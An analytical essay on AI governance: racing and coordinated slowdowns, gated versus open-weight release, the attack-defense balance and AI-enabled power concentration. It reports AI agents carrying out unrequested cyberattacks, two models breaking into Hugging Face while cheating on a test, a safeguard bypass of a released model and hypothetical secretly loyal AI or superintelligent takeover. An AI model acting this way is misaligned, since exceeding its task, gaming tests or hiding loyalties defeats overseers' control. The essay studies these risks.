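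The second argument also undermines the model's assumption that the winner takes everything. If the losing country keeps its independence and gets similar technology a year later, e is far below 1 and neither side has much reason to take risks. But a government will slow down only if it believes this about its rival and expects the rival to believe it too. The third argument is the most open to objection, because if cooperation failed, showing that racing was dangerous would not show that stopping alone was safer.

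Their argument removes a common reason for a national AGI project, which is to win the competition. Someone who wants a single project because it could slow down can still accept the whole argument.

### Competition that rewards safety

Competition can also push developers to be more careful. Hadshar and Davidson note that companies have reasons to scrutinize each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and says that Anthropic exists partly to start one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that when a recruit joins because of one of Anthropic's safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks the effect is strongest when the leading company sets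 the example, but admits that staying in the lead also speeds up the field.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that when a company races to build superintelligence so that it can lead on safety, it draws its rivals into competing on both. He considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so he thinks this is a poor trade, particularly since a company could set the same example from second place.

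The evidence supports Amodei on whether rivals copy each other's safeguards and Mowshowitz on the pace of development, which has sped up. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that when Anthropic promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. But evaluators cost a company far less than a long delay would. METR, a nonprofit that studied Anthropic's internal data, estimates that the company is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News. METR attributes much of the increase to help from AI itself.

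### The 2026 calls to slow down

By the summer of 2026, many people at AI companies were saying that the companies could not solve this problem separately. The statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published on July 28, says that leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

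The statement's signers asked for the ability to slow down, without calling for an immediate slowdown. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 1,324 signatures from employees of frontier companies. Signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. He also wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

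Schulman's reason is a good one if each company would slow down once it was sure the others would too. Game theorists call this an assurance problem, and reliable inspection can be enough to solve it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a harder problem, in which each company does better by racing even when it knows the others have slowed down. Inspection alone would then fail, and the agreement would also need penalties for companies that broke it. Private support for a slowdown is consistent with both problems, since in either one people would prefer everyone slowing down to everyone racing.

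Amodei went further than the statement in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argues that companies must improve their models more slowly because AI has begun to speed up its own development and a group of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behavior. He now thought even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used them well.

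He proposed three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, who could check whether the companies were keeping their promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The second step faces a legal obstacle, because an agreement among competitors to delay their products can look like a cartel. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause, and Constantin reports that Amodei wants a waiver from it. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, a hostile essay on Amodei's motives, recounts that Altman and Elon Musk quickly supported the proposal and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported it more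 cautiously. The White House pushed back, and Beijing denounced the idea as a "Cold War playbook".

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. Karpf observes that Amodei wanted to slow a race that his own company was winning. A slowdown that preserved everyone's position would benefit the leader most, so outsiders have a reason to want someone else to set the limits, although the leader's proposal could still be right.

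Some developers have since slowed down. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The company would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence and raising that limit as confidence in safety grew. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展"踩刹车"* (2026), a Chinese news report, they also disclosed that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable model in September, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage. They wanted shared standards so that more cautious companies would not fall behind.

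These delays may gain little time. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates the following median effects.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before using new models for AI research, kept up throughout | 2 weeks until full automation of AI research |
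| 60–90-day wait required by law | 2 months until full automation of AI research |

The training delay has little effect in Lifland's model because Anthropic's other research continues, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay's effect. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so neither an agreement among American companies nor a merged American project would have enough time. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate with China, resuming slowly only if the talks failed. Amodei, however, calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

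### A central developer or an agreement among rivals

None of these proposals calls for a central developer. The July statement leaves the method open, and Amodei's first essay assumes rival companies will keep training their own models under common limits. His November essay proposes legislation that would let the government block dangerous training runs and releases. This would centralize permission to train and release models, at least within the United States, but leave training itself distributed.

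Researchers had worked out versions of such an agreement earlier. *Coordinated Pausing* describes a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops certain work and notifies the others, who stop too. The companies could do this voluntarily, under a contract, through a shared auditor or because the law required it. Each of these options depends less on trust than the one before and gives more power to someone outside the companies.

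OpenAI's charter comes closer to a single project. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes its pledge that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". If every company made and kept this promise, then even without a government takeover, the field would shrink toward one developer just as the race became most dangerous. But each company would have to decide whether the leader deserved its help. In Armstrong's terms, the pledge would work best among companies with low enmity, which would have had the least reason to race.

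## Wide or restricted access to finished models

Agreements to slow down affect when a new model arrives. Once it exists, somebody still has to decide who may use it.

### The attack-defense balance

Wide access gives a model to attackers and defenders alike. Whether people end up safer depends on the attack-defense balance, meaning whether the technology helps those who attack more than those who defend. Suppose a release reaches A attackers, each of whom does extra harm h, and D defenders, each of whom prevents harm g. The release reduces total harm if

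D × g > A × h

Few people are criminals, so defenders usually far outnumber attackers. If there are a thousand defenders for every attacker, releasing a model does more good than harm unless an attacker causes over a thousand times as much harm as a defender prevents. Someone who uses AI to write more convincing scam emails probably causes less harm than that, but someone who uses it to start a pandemic could easily cause more.

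The formula also treats each defender's work as a separate contribution, which is wrong in a weakest-link case. If any one of a thousand engineered viruses could kill billions, stopping 999 of them would not be enough.

Restricting access to a model reduces the number of both attackers and defenders who can use it. In a gated release, a developer gives the full model only to selected users, and may also give everyone else a version with its riskiest functions restricted. This reduces harm if it keeps out most attackers and still lets in the defenders who can do the most good.

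### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Scher takes the urn argument from Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where the balls are inventions of every kind. Most drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one by luck.

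Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from secretly breaking the law, and no institution can reliably solve global problems. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a loss of over half of world output for more than a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

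Nuclear weapons require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. He then compares two less extreme cases in which five semi-skilled people could build a weapon in a year. If the weapon is a single small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If it is an organism that could kill billions after one release, he expects civilization to collapse within a few years. Both weapons are equally easy to make, but a single group could cause the collapse by releasing the organism.

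The number of people with access therefore matters a great deal. Bostrom considers it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction and that no punishment could deter them. If the figure were exactly one in a million, the urn formula would give the following chances.

| People with access | Chance that at least one would commit mass destruction |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
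| 100,000 | 10% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | 99.995% |

Restricting access can therefore reduce risk greatly as long as few people have access. Persuading or treating potential attackers in the whole population would reduce it much less. Bostrom suggests that halving their number might cut the risk from such technologies by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether it would take one attacker or thousands to cause a disaster.

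For biology, Bostrom proposes something similar to a gated AI model. A few closely monitored companies would make DNA to order, instead of anyone being able to buy a machine that makes it. He also wants protective technologies to arrive before the dangerous ones they guard against, or as soon afterward as possible. General protection against black balls would also require constant surveillance of everyone and strong global governance, which he acknowledges could help despots stay in power. Someone who fears that outcome has a reason to accept some limits on access to AI if they would make such surveillance less necessary.

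### Why software is easier to defend

If an AI can find a flaw in a program, the program's owners can use the same AI to find it before attackers do, then send every user a fix. Developers can also check new programs this way before anyone installs them, so software could eventually become much safer.

Defenses against a biological attack take longer to deploy than a software update. A model might help scientists design a vaccine quickly, but they would still have to test it, manufacture it and get it to billions of people. In his July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Amodei worries that capable models could help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon. He says defending against it would take years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American program to produce COVID-19 vaccines.

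Some biological defenses could be ready in advance. AI Frontiers points out that companies selling synthetic DNA can help block dangerous uses, and Bostrom recommends better outbreak monitoring and air filtration. These measures would work whichever model an attacker used. But giving the newest model to another million people would do little to get them in place sooner, because the work is mostly physical and administrative.

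If restricting access to a model keeps a capability from attackers for six months, it protects people only where defenders can prepare within that time. Defenders may be able to repair a web browser in six months but need far longer to vaccinate a country.

### The release and withdrawal of Mythos and Fable

Anthropic tried this approach with software in 2026. *Project Glasswing* (2026), its April 7 announcement, reports that the company's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

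Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level before long and wanted defenders to start first. It gave Mythos Preview to companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised up to $100 million in free use. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports that about 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries later joined the program.

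On June 9, Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. The public could use Fable 5, while a small number of trusted partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Fable passed questions about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Opus 4.8. According to an early Anthropic figure reported by Fortune (2026), at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable. Anthropic therefore gave most users nearly all of the new model's abilities and restricted only the most dangerous ones.

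Three days later, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those working for the company. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

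The government's order to cut off Fable followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed the model's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download for free.

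Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects dangerous requests. It blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless coding requests. The government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that officials had spent the time ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

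Anthropic had the stronger argument about this flaw, at least according to its own test results. But the episode also shows an advantage of closed models. The company could switch off every copy within hours and restore the model in a repaired version less than three weeks later. If Fable's weights had been public, neither the company nor the government could have done this.

### What the head start did for defenders

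Organizations that controlled their own code gained the most. According to Anthropic's first progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older model. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

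Progress was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 530 serious bugs to maintainers, who had patched 75. Many of the reports were recent, and a serious bug took two weeks to patch on average. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

The backlog remained months later. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) checked the public records in September on behalf of VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws. By then Anthropic had reported 26,153 findings, of which 2,736 had reached its public ledger and 202 were fixed. Anthropic's own dashboard listed 421 fixes, still only 1.6% of the findings.

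Some of the remaining flaws may not have needed fixing. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, disputes that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models and complains that Anthropic has withheld the details others would need to check its claims.

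If finding flaws is no longer the slow step, giving the model to more people does not necessarily help. An unrestricted release in April would have let attackers use the model immediately, while the maintainers would have received even more reports than they could handle. Anthropic has since said it will gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing and fixing them.

Wide access was useful, however, to companies with their own engineers. Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale, helped patch more than 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after Anthropic launched a security tool for business customers. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to these companies fixing their own code. Much defensive work therefore did not require the restricted model.

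### Whether attackers have gained

The number of known flaws has risen much faster than the number that attackers quickly exploit. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, counted about 2,500 serious flaws that 21 major organizations disclosed in July, roughly five times the monthly record before Mythos. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) found that attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, about the same as in earlier periods. Attackers were known to have exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI's help, or 1.3%, which was close to the rate for all flaws.

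One measure moved in the attackers' favor. Among flaws that attackers exploited, the median time from publication to the first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80. The security company Recorded Future (2026) found that attackers who used AI during this period mostly used it to enhance familiar methods.

Garrity concludes that the danger has been overhyped so far, and that giving defenders access to better models will probably help them more than it helps attackers. The figures are consistent with that view, but they would look much the same if restricting access had worked. Most of the period they cover came before Fable's release, and attackers who discover a flaw with AI have no reason to tell anyone. A better test will come when a model with Mythos's abilities is available without safeguards.

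Restrictions on customers also don't protect anyone from the developer's own systems. In late July, OpenAI reported that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. According to Epoch AI, the models combined at least three previously unknown flaws. One of the models was unreleased, so limits on customer access did not apply to it.

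### What restrictions cost the people they exclude

The June order interrupted access to a product that, by Anthropic's account, reached hundreds of millions of people. It also created work for businesses that kept using such models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that companies might have to prevent foreign employees, and any software acting for them, from sending requests to a controlled model. Companies could face the same requirement with future models.

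Ordinary safeguards cause smaller but more constant problems. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, because this makes it harder to slip a harmful one through. A programmer trying to fix a security problem may therefore get an answer from a weaker model. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of less restricted access, which helps those who qualify and are willing to wait.

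Users may not know about a restriction. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) describes how Anthropic at first had Fable give weaker answers to some AI researchers without telling them. The aim was to prevent distillation, in which developers train one model on another's outputs. Anthropic apologized and made this safeguard visible two days after the release.

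The Stimson Center, a foreign-policy think tank, also argues that other countries learned from the June order that Washington could cut them off at any time, which might push them toward Chinese models. Relying on a few providers also carries a political danger at home. The center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos but worries that restricting access distracts from fixing vulnerable systems. It notes that the administration proposed cutting $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget.

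Restricting access is compatible with making repairs, and Glasswing was an attempt to do both. But a government that restricts a model and cuts the budget for defense wastes much of the time that the restriction gains.

### The July 2026 dispute over open weights

In July 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, Kimi K3's release prompted American companies to defend open weights while the administration was considering action against Chinese developers. Nvidia, Meta and dozens of others signed an open letter dated July 24, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), published on Microsoft's website. Google and OpenAI signed it that weekend.

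The signers make two main safety arguments. First, when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparable models, and open models let many teams look for flaws and fix them. Second, attackers can breach or misuse closed models too, and these models may fail in ways outsiders can't detect. If everyone depends on a few closed models, each becomes a single point of failure. The signers concede that developers can't control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace.

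The first argument is convincing when attackers already have equally good models. It is weaker for a new frontier model, because releasing it may give attackers a capability they lacked. The second is a good reason to want several independent models, but open weights may not provide them. According to AI Frontiers, by August 2025 developers had shared over 160,000 derivatives of Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's family of open models. If the originals had a hidden flaw, many of the derivatives could have inherited it, and nobody could have updated them all.

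Amodei replied three days later in a statement for Anthropic. He says the company has never advocated a ban on open weights, and he calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argues that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. But he says open models may be riskier than closed ones, because safeguards and monitoring are very difficult to apply to them and nobody can withdraw the weights after release. He thinks broad access is at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders. He would settle the question case by case, through mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

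Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and David Sacks, a White House adviser, was among those who accused it of using safety to protect its business. Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run open models. These interests don't make either side's argument wrong. OpenAI and Google signed the letter even though they, like Anthropic, compete with open models.

Testing can show what a model enables an attacker to do, but not how quickly hospitals, factories and software maintainers can respond, which also affects the balance between attack and defense. For an open model, testers would have to remove the safeguards first, since users can. AI Frontiers, which supports open release, concedes that removing them is sometimes trivially easy.

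To pass the tests in Amodei's proposal, an open model would have to lack dangerous abilities, while a closed model could have them but refuse to use them. If regulators could block models that failed, an open model as good at hacking as Mythos might never be legal, even without a ban on open weights. Amodei opposes such a ban, which is consistent with his proposal, but the proposal could still stop the open release of frontier models.

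Better safeguards could change this. Amodei mentions promising research on "modular training strategies" by Anthropic and the company AE Studio. If developers could leave a dangerous ability out of the weights they release, users could not switch it back on. Leaving out dangerous abilities may be easier for biology than for hacking. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking skill to its general strength in coding and reasoning, which are among the abilities customers most want.

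AI Frontiers would instead put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, permitting powerful open models unless there is good evidence of an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures can't reduce. In August 2025, it supported this position by arguing that even the best models gave bad actors only a negligible advantage. Mythos has since made that claim outdated for hacking.

### How far open models lag

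Restricting access to a closed model loses most of its value once an open model can do the same things. In August 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander estimated that open models trail closed ones by about six months and said the gap had been stable for several years. The Stimson Center cites an estimate of six to nine months by Nathan Lambert, a researcher who follows open models. Amodei thinks distillation can bring the best Chinese models to within a few months of the best American ones.

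How far open models lag behind the leaders may vary between abilities. An open model can nearly match the leaders on a general benchmark, as GLM 5.2 did, and still be worse at hacking. But if the lag of six to nine months also applies to hacking, an open equivalent of Mythos Preview should appear between October 2026 and January 2027. Judging by Garrity's September count, most of the flaws that Anthropic has found in open-source software will still be unfixed then.

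### The case for waiting

Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that opponents of open weights should not seek a ban yet. He doubts that open weights can last, but he values the independence they give users and thinks a campaign against them now would fail. He observes that governments seldom act on a predicted disaster but react strongly after a small one happens. He therefore thinks safety advocates should save their influence for dangers that would not be preceded by a smaller disaster.

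Alexander expects that criminals who hack people with open models would cause billions of dollars in damage, and that governments would ban open weights long before the internet collapsed. He applies the same reasoning to bioterrorism. Most bioterrorists have been incompetent, and the median death toll of the attacks Wikipedia lists is zero. AI would make such attacks twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, so the first sign might be an anthrax campaign that killed two people instead of one. He expects the government to panic at that point.

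He makes an exception for a takeover by superintelligent AI, which would hide its intentions until it was ready. But he thinks open weights add little to this danger. If the leading companies managed to align their systems, their six-month lead would give them time to warn everyone and prepare. If they failed, their own closed models would become dangerous before any open ones did.

Alexander identifies the main weakness himself. Bioterrorism is rare and AI is improving quickly, so there might be no attacks between the twofold and the thousandfold improvement, which are about nine doublings apart. The table assumes, purely for illustration, an average of one attempted AI-assisted attack every two years.

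| Time for attacks to become twice as effective | Time from 2 times to 1,000 times | Chance of no attempt in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9 years | 1% |
| 6 months | 4.5 years | 11% |
| 1 month | 9 months | 69% |

Waiting looks reasonable in the first row but reckless in the last. Alexander expects AI to make attempts more common as well as more deadly. With one attempt a year, the chance of no warning would fall from 69% to 47%, which is still high. He also expects hacking to alarm governments in time. That alarm could help even with biology, because a ban on releasing powerful open models would cover both abilities.

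However, the dangers may not grow so smoothly. Bostrom thinks a technology that makes it easy for an average person to kill at least a million people may be roughly as likely to let them kill a billion, or everyone, as to let them kill only a million. In that case, the first attack could be the catastrophe. Attacks using a hacking model are more likely to serve as a useful warning, since hackers attack all the time and their victims usually survive.

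The June order supports Alexander's prediction that governments will react quickly, since officials acted within days of learning about a minor problem that had harmed no one. But the order worked because one company could switch the model off. After the first anthrax death, a ban on open weights would prevent new releases in the countries that adopted it, but existing copies would keep working. China releases the best open models, so an effective ban would also need its agreement. Bostrom warns that such agreements can take decades, as the slow progress of nuclear disarmament shows, and that the time between a clear warning and a catastrophe could be very short.

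A government could delay a ban while preparing for one. It could begin negotiating with China, fund software repairs and require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. These steps would be useful even if Alexander is wrong and open weights prove safe enough to keep.

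## How central control could lead to lasting rule by a few

A government could license every frontier model and ban open weights without merging the companies that train them. The main objection to going further and merging them is that whoever ran the merged project might end up ruling everyone else. That would require power to become far more concentrated than it is now. No country earns more than a quarter of global GDP and no company earns as much as 1%, according to *Extreme power concentration*, an introduction to the problem by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours.

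### What changes when rivals merge

In Forethought's research note, Hadshar and Davidson describe several ways a single Western project would gain power. The simplest is that it would have more resources than any of the companies it replaced.

If the frontier AI companies merged, the combined project would also lose its best-informed critics, because most of them would work for it. People who train frontier models are better placed than almost anyone to notice that another company's model is unsafe or favors its owner, and as competitors they have a commercial reason to say so.

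Competition also gives companies a strong reason to sell better products sooner, to more people and at lower prices. A company that withheld its best model would lose customers to its rivals, but a single project would have no rivals. Hadshar and Davidson therefore expect everyone outside the project to have worse AI, at a time when AI may do far more for people than today's chatbots. This gap could also affect politics. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, describes AI as a crucial tool of repression but also as a means for citizens to organize, resist and hold governments accountable. If officials had much better AI than their critics, the balance would shift toward repression.

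A single project would probably also work more closely with the government, because the president can pay close attention to one project but not to ten. The project would gain access to the government's other resources. The two would also become less independent of each other, since officials who now investigate AI companies would be investigating their own partner.

How much a merger of AI companies concentrates power depends on how they would operate without it. If two companies already work closely with the White House and sell their best models to few outsiders, merging them concentrates power only a little further.

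### Coups that need few people

These changes would be less dangerous if a would-be ruler still needed thousands of willing helpers. Even dictators now depend on soldiers to use force, civil servants to carry out decisions and workers to keep the economy running, all of whom can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this dependence.

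Suppose a coup needs 100 officers and officials, each with a 5% chance of refusing and raising the alarm. The chance that none of them does is 0.95^100, or 0.6%. If AI systems carry out most of the coup and only five people have to take part, the chance rises to 77%. The same formula makes many AI projects look dangerous. Real refusals are not independent, since soldiers often wait to see which side others join, but a plot with five members still has far fewer people who might stop it.

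Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could make lasting rule by a few people possible. One is for a leader to replace people with AI systems that obey only him. The danger is greatest in the military. A head of state could push for weapons that put his commands first despite legal limits, and competition with other countries could lead the military to deploy them hastily. He could also use obedient AI in the civil service to watch and censor his opponents, then dismantle democracy gradually. Strikes would achieve little if AI could do the strikers' jobs.

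AI systems could also have secret loyalties, appearing to serve the law and the public while working for someone else. A chief executive who had replaced his staff with obedient AI could tell it to build a secretly loyal successor without any other human knowing. That successor could then design later systems. Military robots with secret loyalties might pass every security test, then join a coup after the army had deployed them.

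Finally, a few officials or executives might have exclusive access to AI that surpasses the best human experts at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. They could use it to gain enough power to stage a coup.

Secret loyalties would be easier to discover if there were several independent developers. If researchers at each of four rival companies had a 30% chance of detecting a secret loyalty in a fifth company's model, at least one of the four would detect it 76% of the time. That assumes they search in different ways and have enough access to the model. If they all relied on the same test, the figure would be closer to 30%.

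In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026), the political scientist Seva Gunitsky doubts that automation would free a ruler from his subordinates, but he explains why autocrats find the idea attractive. Their most capable generals are also the best placed to overthrow them, so they tend to appoint loyal mediocrities and govern badly as a result. AI seems to offer competence without disloyalty. The prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced this year that AI agents would take over half of the federal government's operations within two years.

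But somebody has to build, maintain and retrain the systems, and the ruler can't judge that work. Gunitsky and Bruce Schneier call the engineers who do it "digital praetorians", after the Roman guards who eventually auctioned the empire. During a revolt, they could delay alerts or switch off a recognition system while they struck a deal with the rebels. Officials can resist as well. A Chinese system called Zero Trust compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for offenses such as embezzlement. Local governments began rolling it back in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. Most autocracies also can't build frontier AI and would have to rent it from abroad. The American order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos in June showed how suddenly a foreign supplier can cut them off.

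This is good evidence that a ruler who automated his state today would still depend on somebody. It is weaker evidence against rule by a few, because the Roman guards sold the empire rather than returning it to its citizens. In a single Western project, the engineers would be the project's own staff, and they might seize power themselves. Gunitsky also limits his argument to the foreseeable future. If AI systems learn to build and maintain their successors, as in Davidson and colleagues' example of the chief executive, a ruler would no longer need even the engineers and could discard the supporters who had helped him take power. 80,000 Hours adds that people with this much power would probably use their advantage in AI to entrench themselves, so the harm could last a very long time.

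### An estimate of the risk

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future. Forethought's newsletter published the pseudonymous article in November 2026.

The 23% estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that researchers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Someone who gave the first assumption an 80% chance and the second, given the first, a 60% chance would put the overall risk from this source at 0.8 × 0.6 × 23%, or about 11%. The scenario requires a solution to Bostrom's control problem because an AI that ignored its owners' orders could not help them stage a coup.

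Presidents, prime ministers and dictators play a part in more than half of the 23%. The two largest routes are an autocracy pulling ahead of democratic countries in AI and the elected leader of a democracy joining forces with a top AI company. Routes through company leaders alone add up to about 8%, or roughly a third of the total. nonplus explains that a company has to get past its own government, which can see that the company is becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

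The numbers combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and nonplus gives them wide ranges. Such a model can keep someone's judgments consistent, but it can't correct them, and small changes in the inputs can have large effects. For example, a route to power with four steps has a 6% chance of succeeding if each step has a 50% chance, and a 13% chance if each step has a 60% chance.

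The reasoning about companies is easier to check than the total. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) makes the same argument, that a government starts with far more hard power than a company, can monitor the company and can take it over by force if necessary. A government-run project does not face these limits. Putting AI development under government control would therefore remove the main reason nonplus's figure for companies is low.

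*AGI and World Government* favors a government-led project over a private one if the first project to build AGI is likely to become a world government. A company would by default build its AI to obey its chief executive or its board and shareholders, and nobody designed corporate governance to hold political power. Democracy is at least the best method of governing that people have tried. So although a company may be less likely than a government to gain control of the world, its control could be worse if it did.

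Nonplus's figures also do not compare a single Western project with several, which would require a separate estimate of how a merger changes the risk from each route. Suppose, with invented figures, that several Western projects carry a 10% risk of rule by a foreign autocrat and a 10% risk of rule by a small Western group. If a merger cut the first risk to 8% but raised the second to 15%, the total would rise from 20% to 23%. If it cut the first to 4% and raised the second only to 12%, the total would fall to 16%. Someone who favors a merger to beat China needs to believe something like the second pair of figures.

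### More decisive AI gives its controller more power

The best-known reason for wanting one careful project is that a misaligned AI could overpower humanity. But an AI that could do this against its developers' wishes could also do it on their orders, so the same premise is a reason to fear the project's leaders.

*AGI and World Government* explains how the first project could become so powerful. In an intelligence explosion, AI would speed up its own improvement and quickly turn AGI into superintelligence. The project might then automate almost the whole economy, very rapidly build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and sabotage their AI programs. It might also give power back by publishing its models or handing them to elected leaders, but that would be the project's choice. Forethought presents these possibilities as speculative and says they would be more likely if progress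 were fast, continued for a long time and depended little on anyone outside the project.

When AI improves faster, the same lead in time produces a larger gap in capability. If AI capability doubles every year by some measure, a project three months ahead of its nearest rival is 19% more capable. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes the project eight times as capable as that rival.

A belief in decisive AI does not settle the matter, for much the same reason that higher stakes do not. Let d be the chance that AI proves powerful enough for whoever controls it to dominate everyone else. Suppose that in this case, a single project would lower the chance of an AI takeover by a and raise the chance of a lasting tyranny by b, compared with several projects. The chance of avoiding both disasters then changes by

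d × (a − b)

If a is 10 percentage points and b is 15, a single project lowers the chance of avoiding both by 1 point when d is 20% and by 4 points when d is 80%, so several projects are better either way.

The two risks are less closely linked if the main fear is misuse. An engineered virus could kill billions of people, but it would be a poor tool for governing the survivors. Someone who worries mostly about pandemics can therefore favor central control of dangerous biological abilities without thinking they would make the controller a dictator. But a general-purpose model with those abilities might also be able to plan a coup, so a body that controlled the whole model would have both abilities.

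### Whether separate projects would prevent it

Power could become concentrated even under distributed development, because rival AI companies rely on a small number of suppliers. Many use chips designed by Nvidia, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's most advanced chips. A government that controlled these suppliers could decide which developers survived, without merging the developers. If the suppliers stayed independent, they could act as a check on anyone trying to dominate AI development, who would still need their chips.

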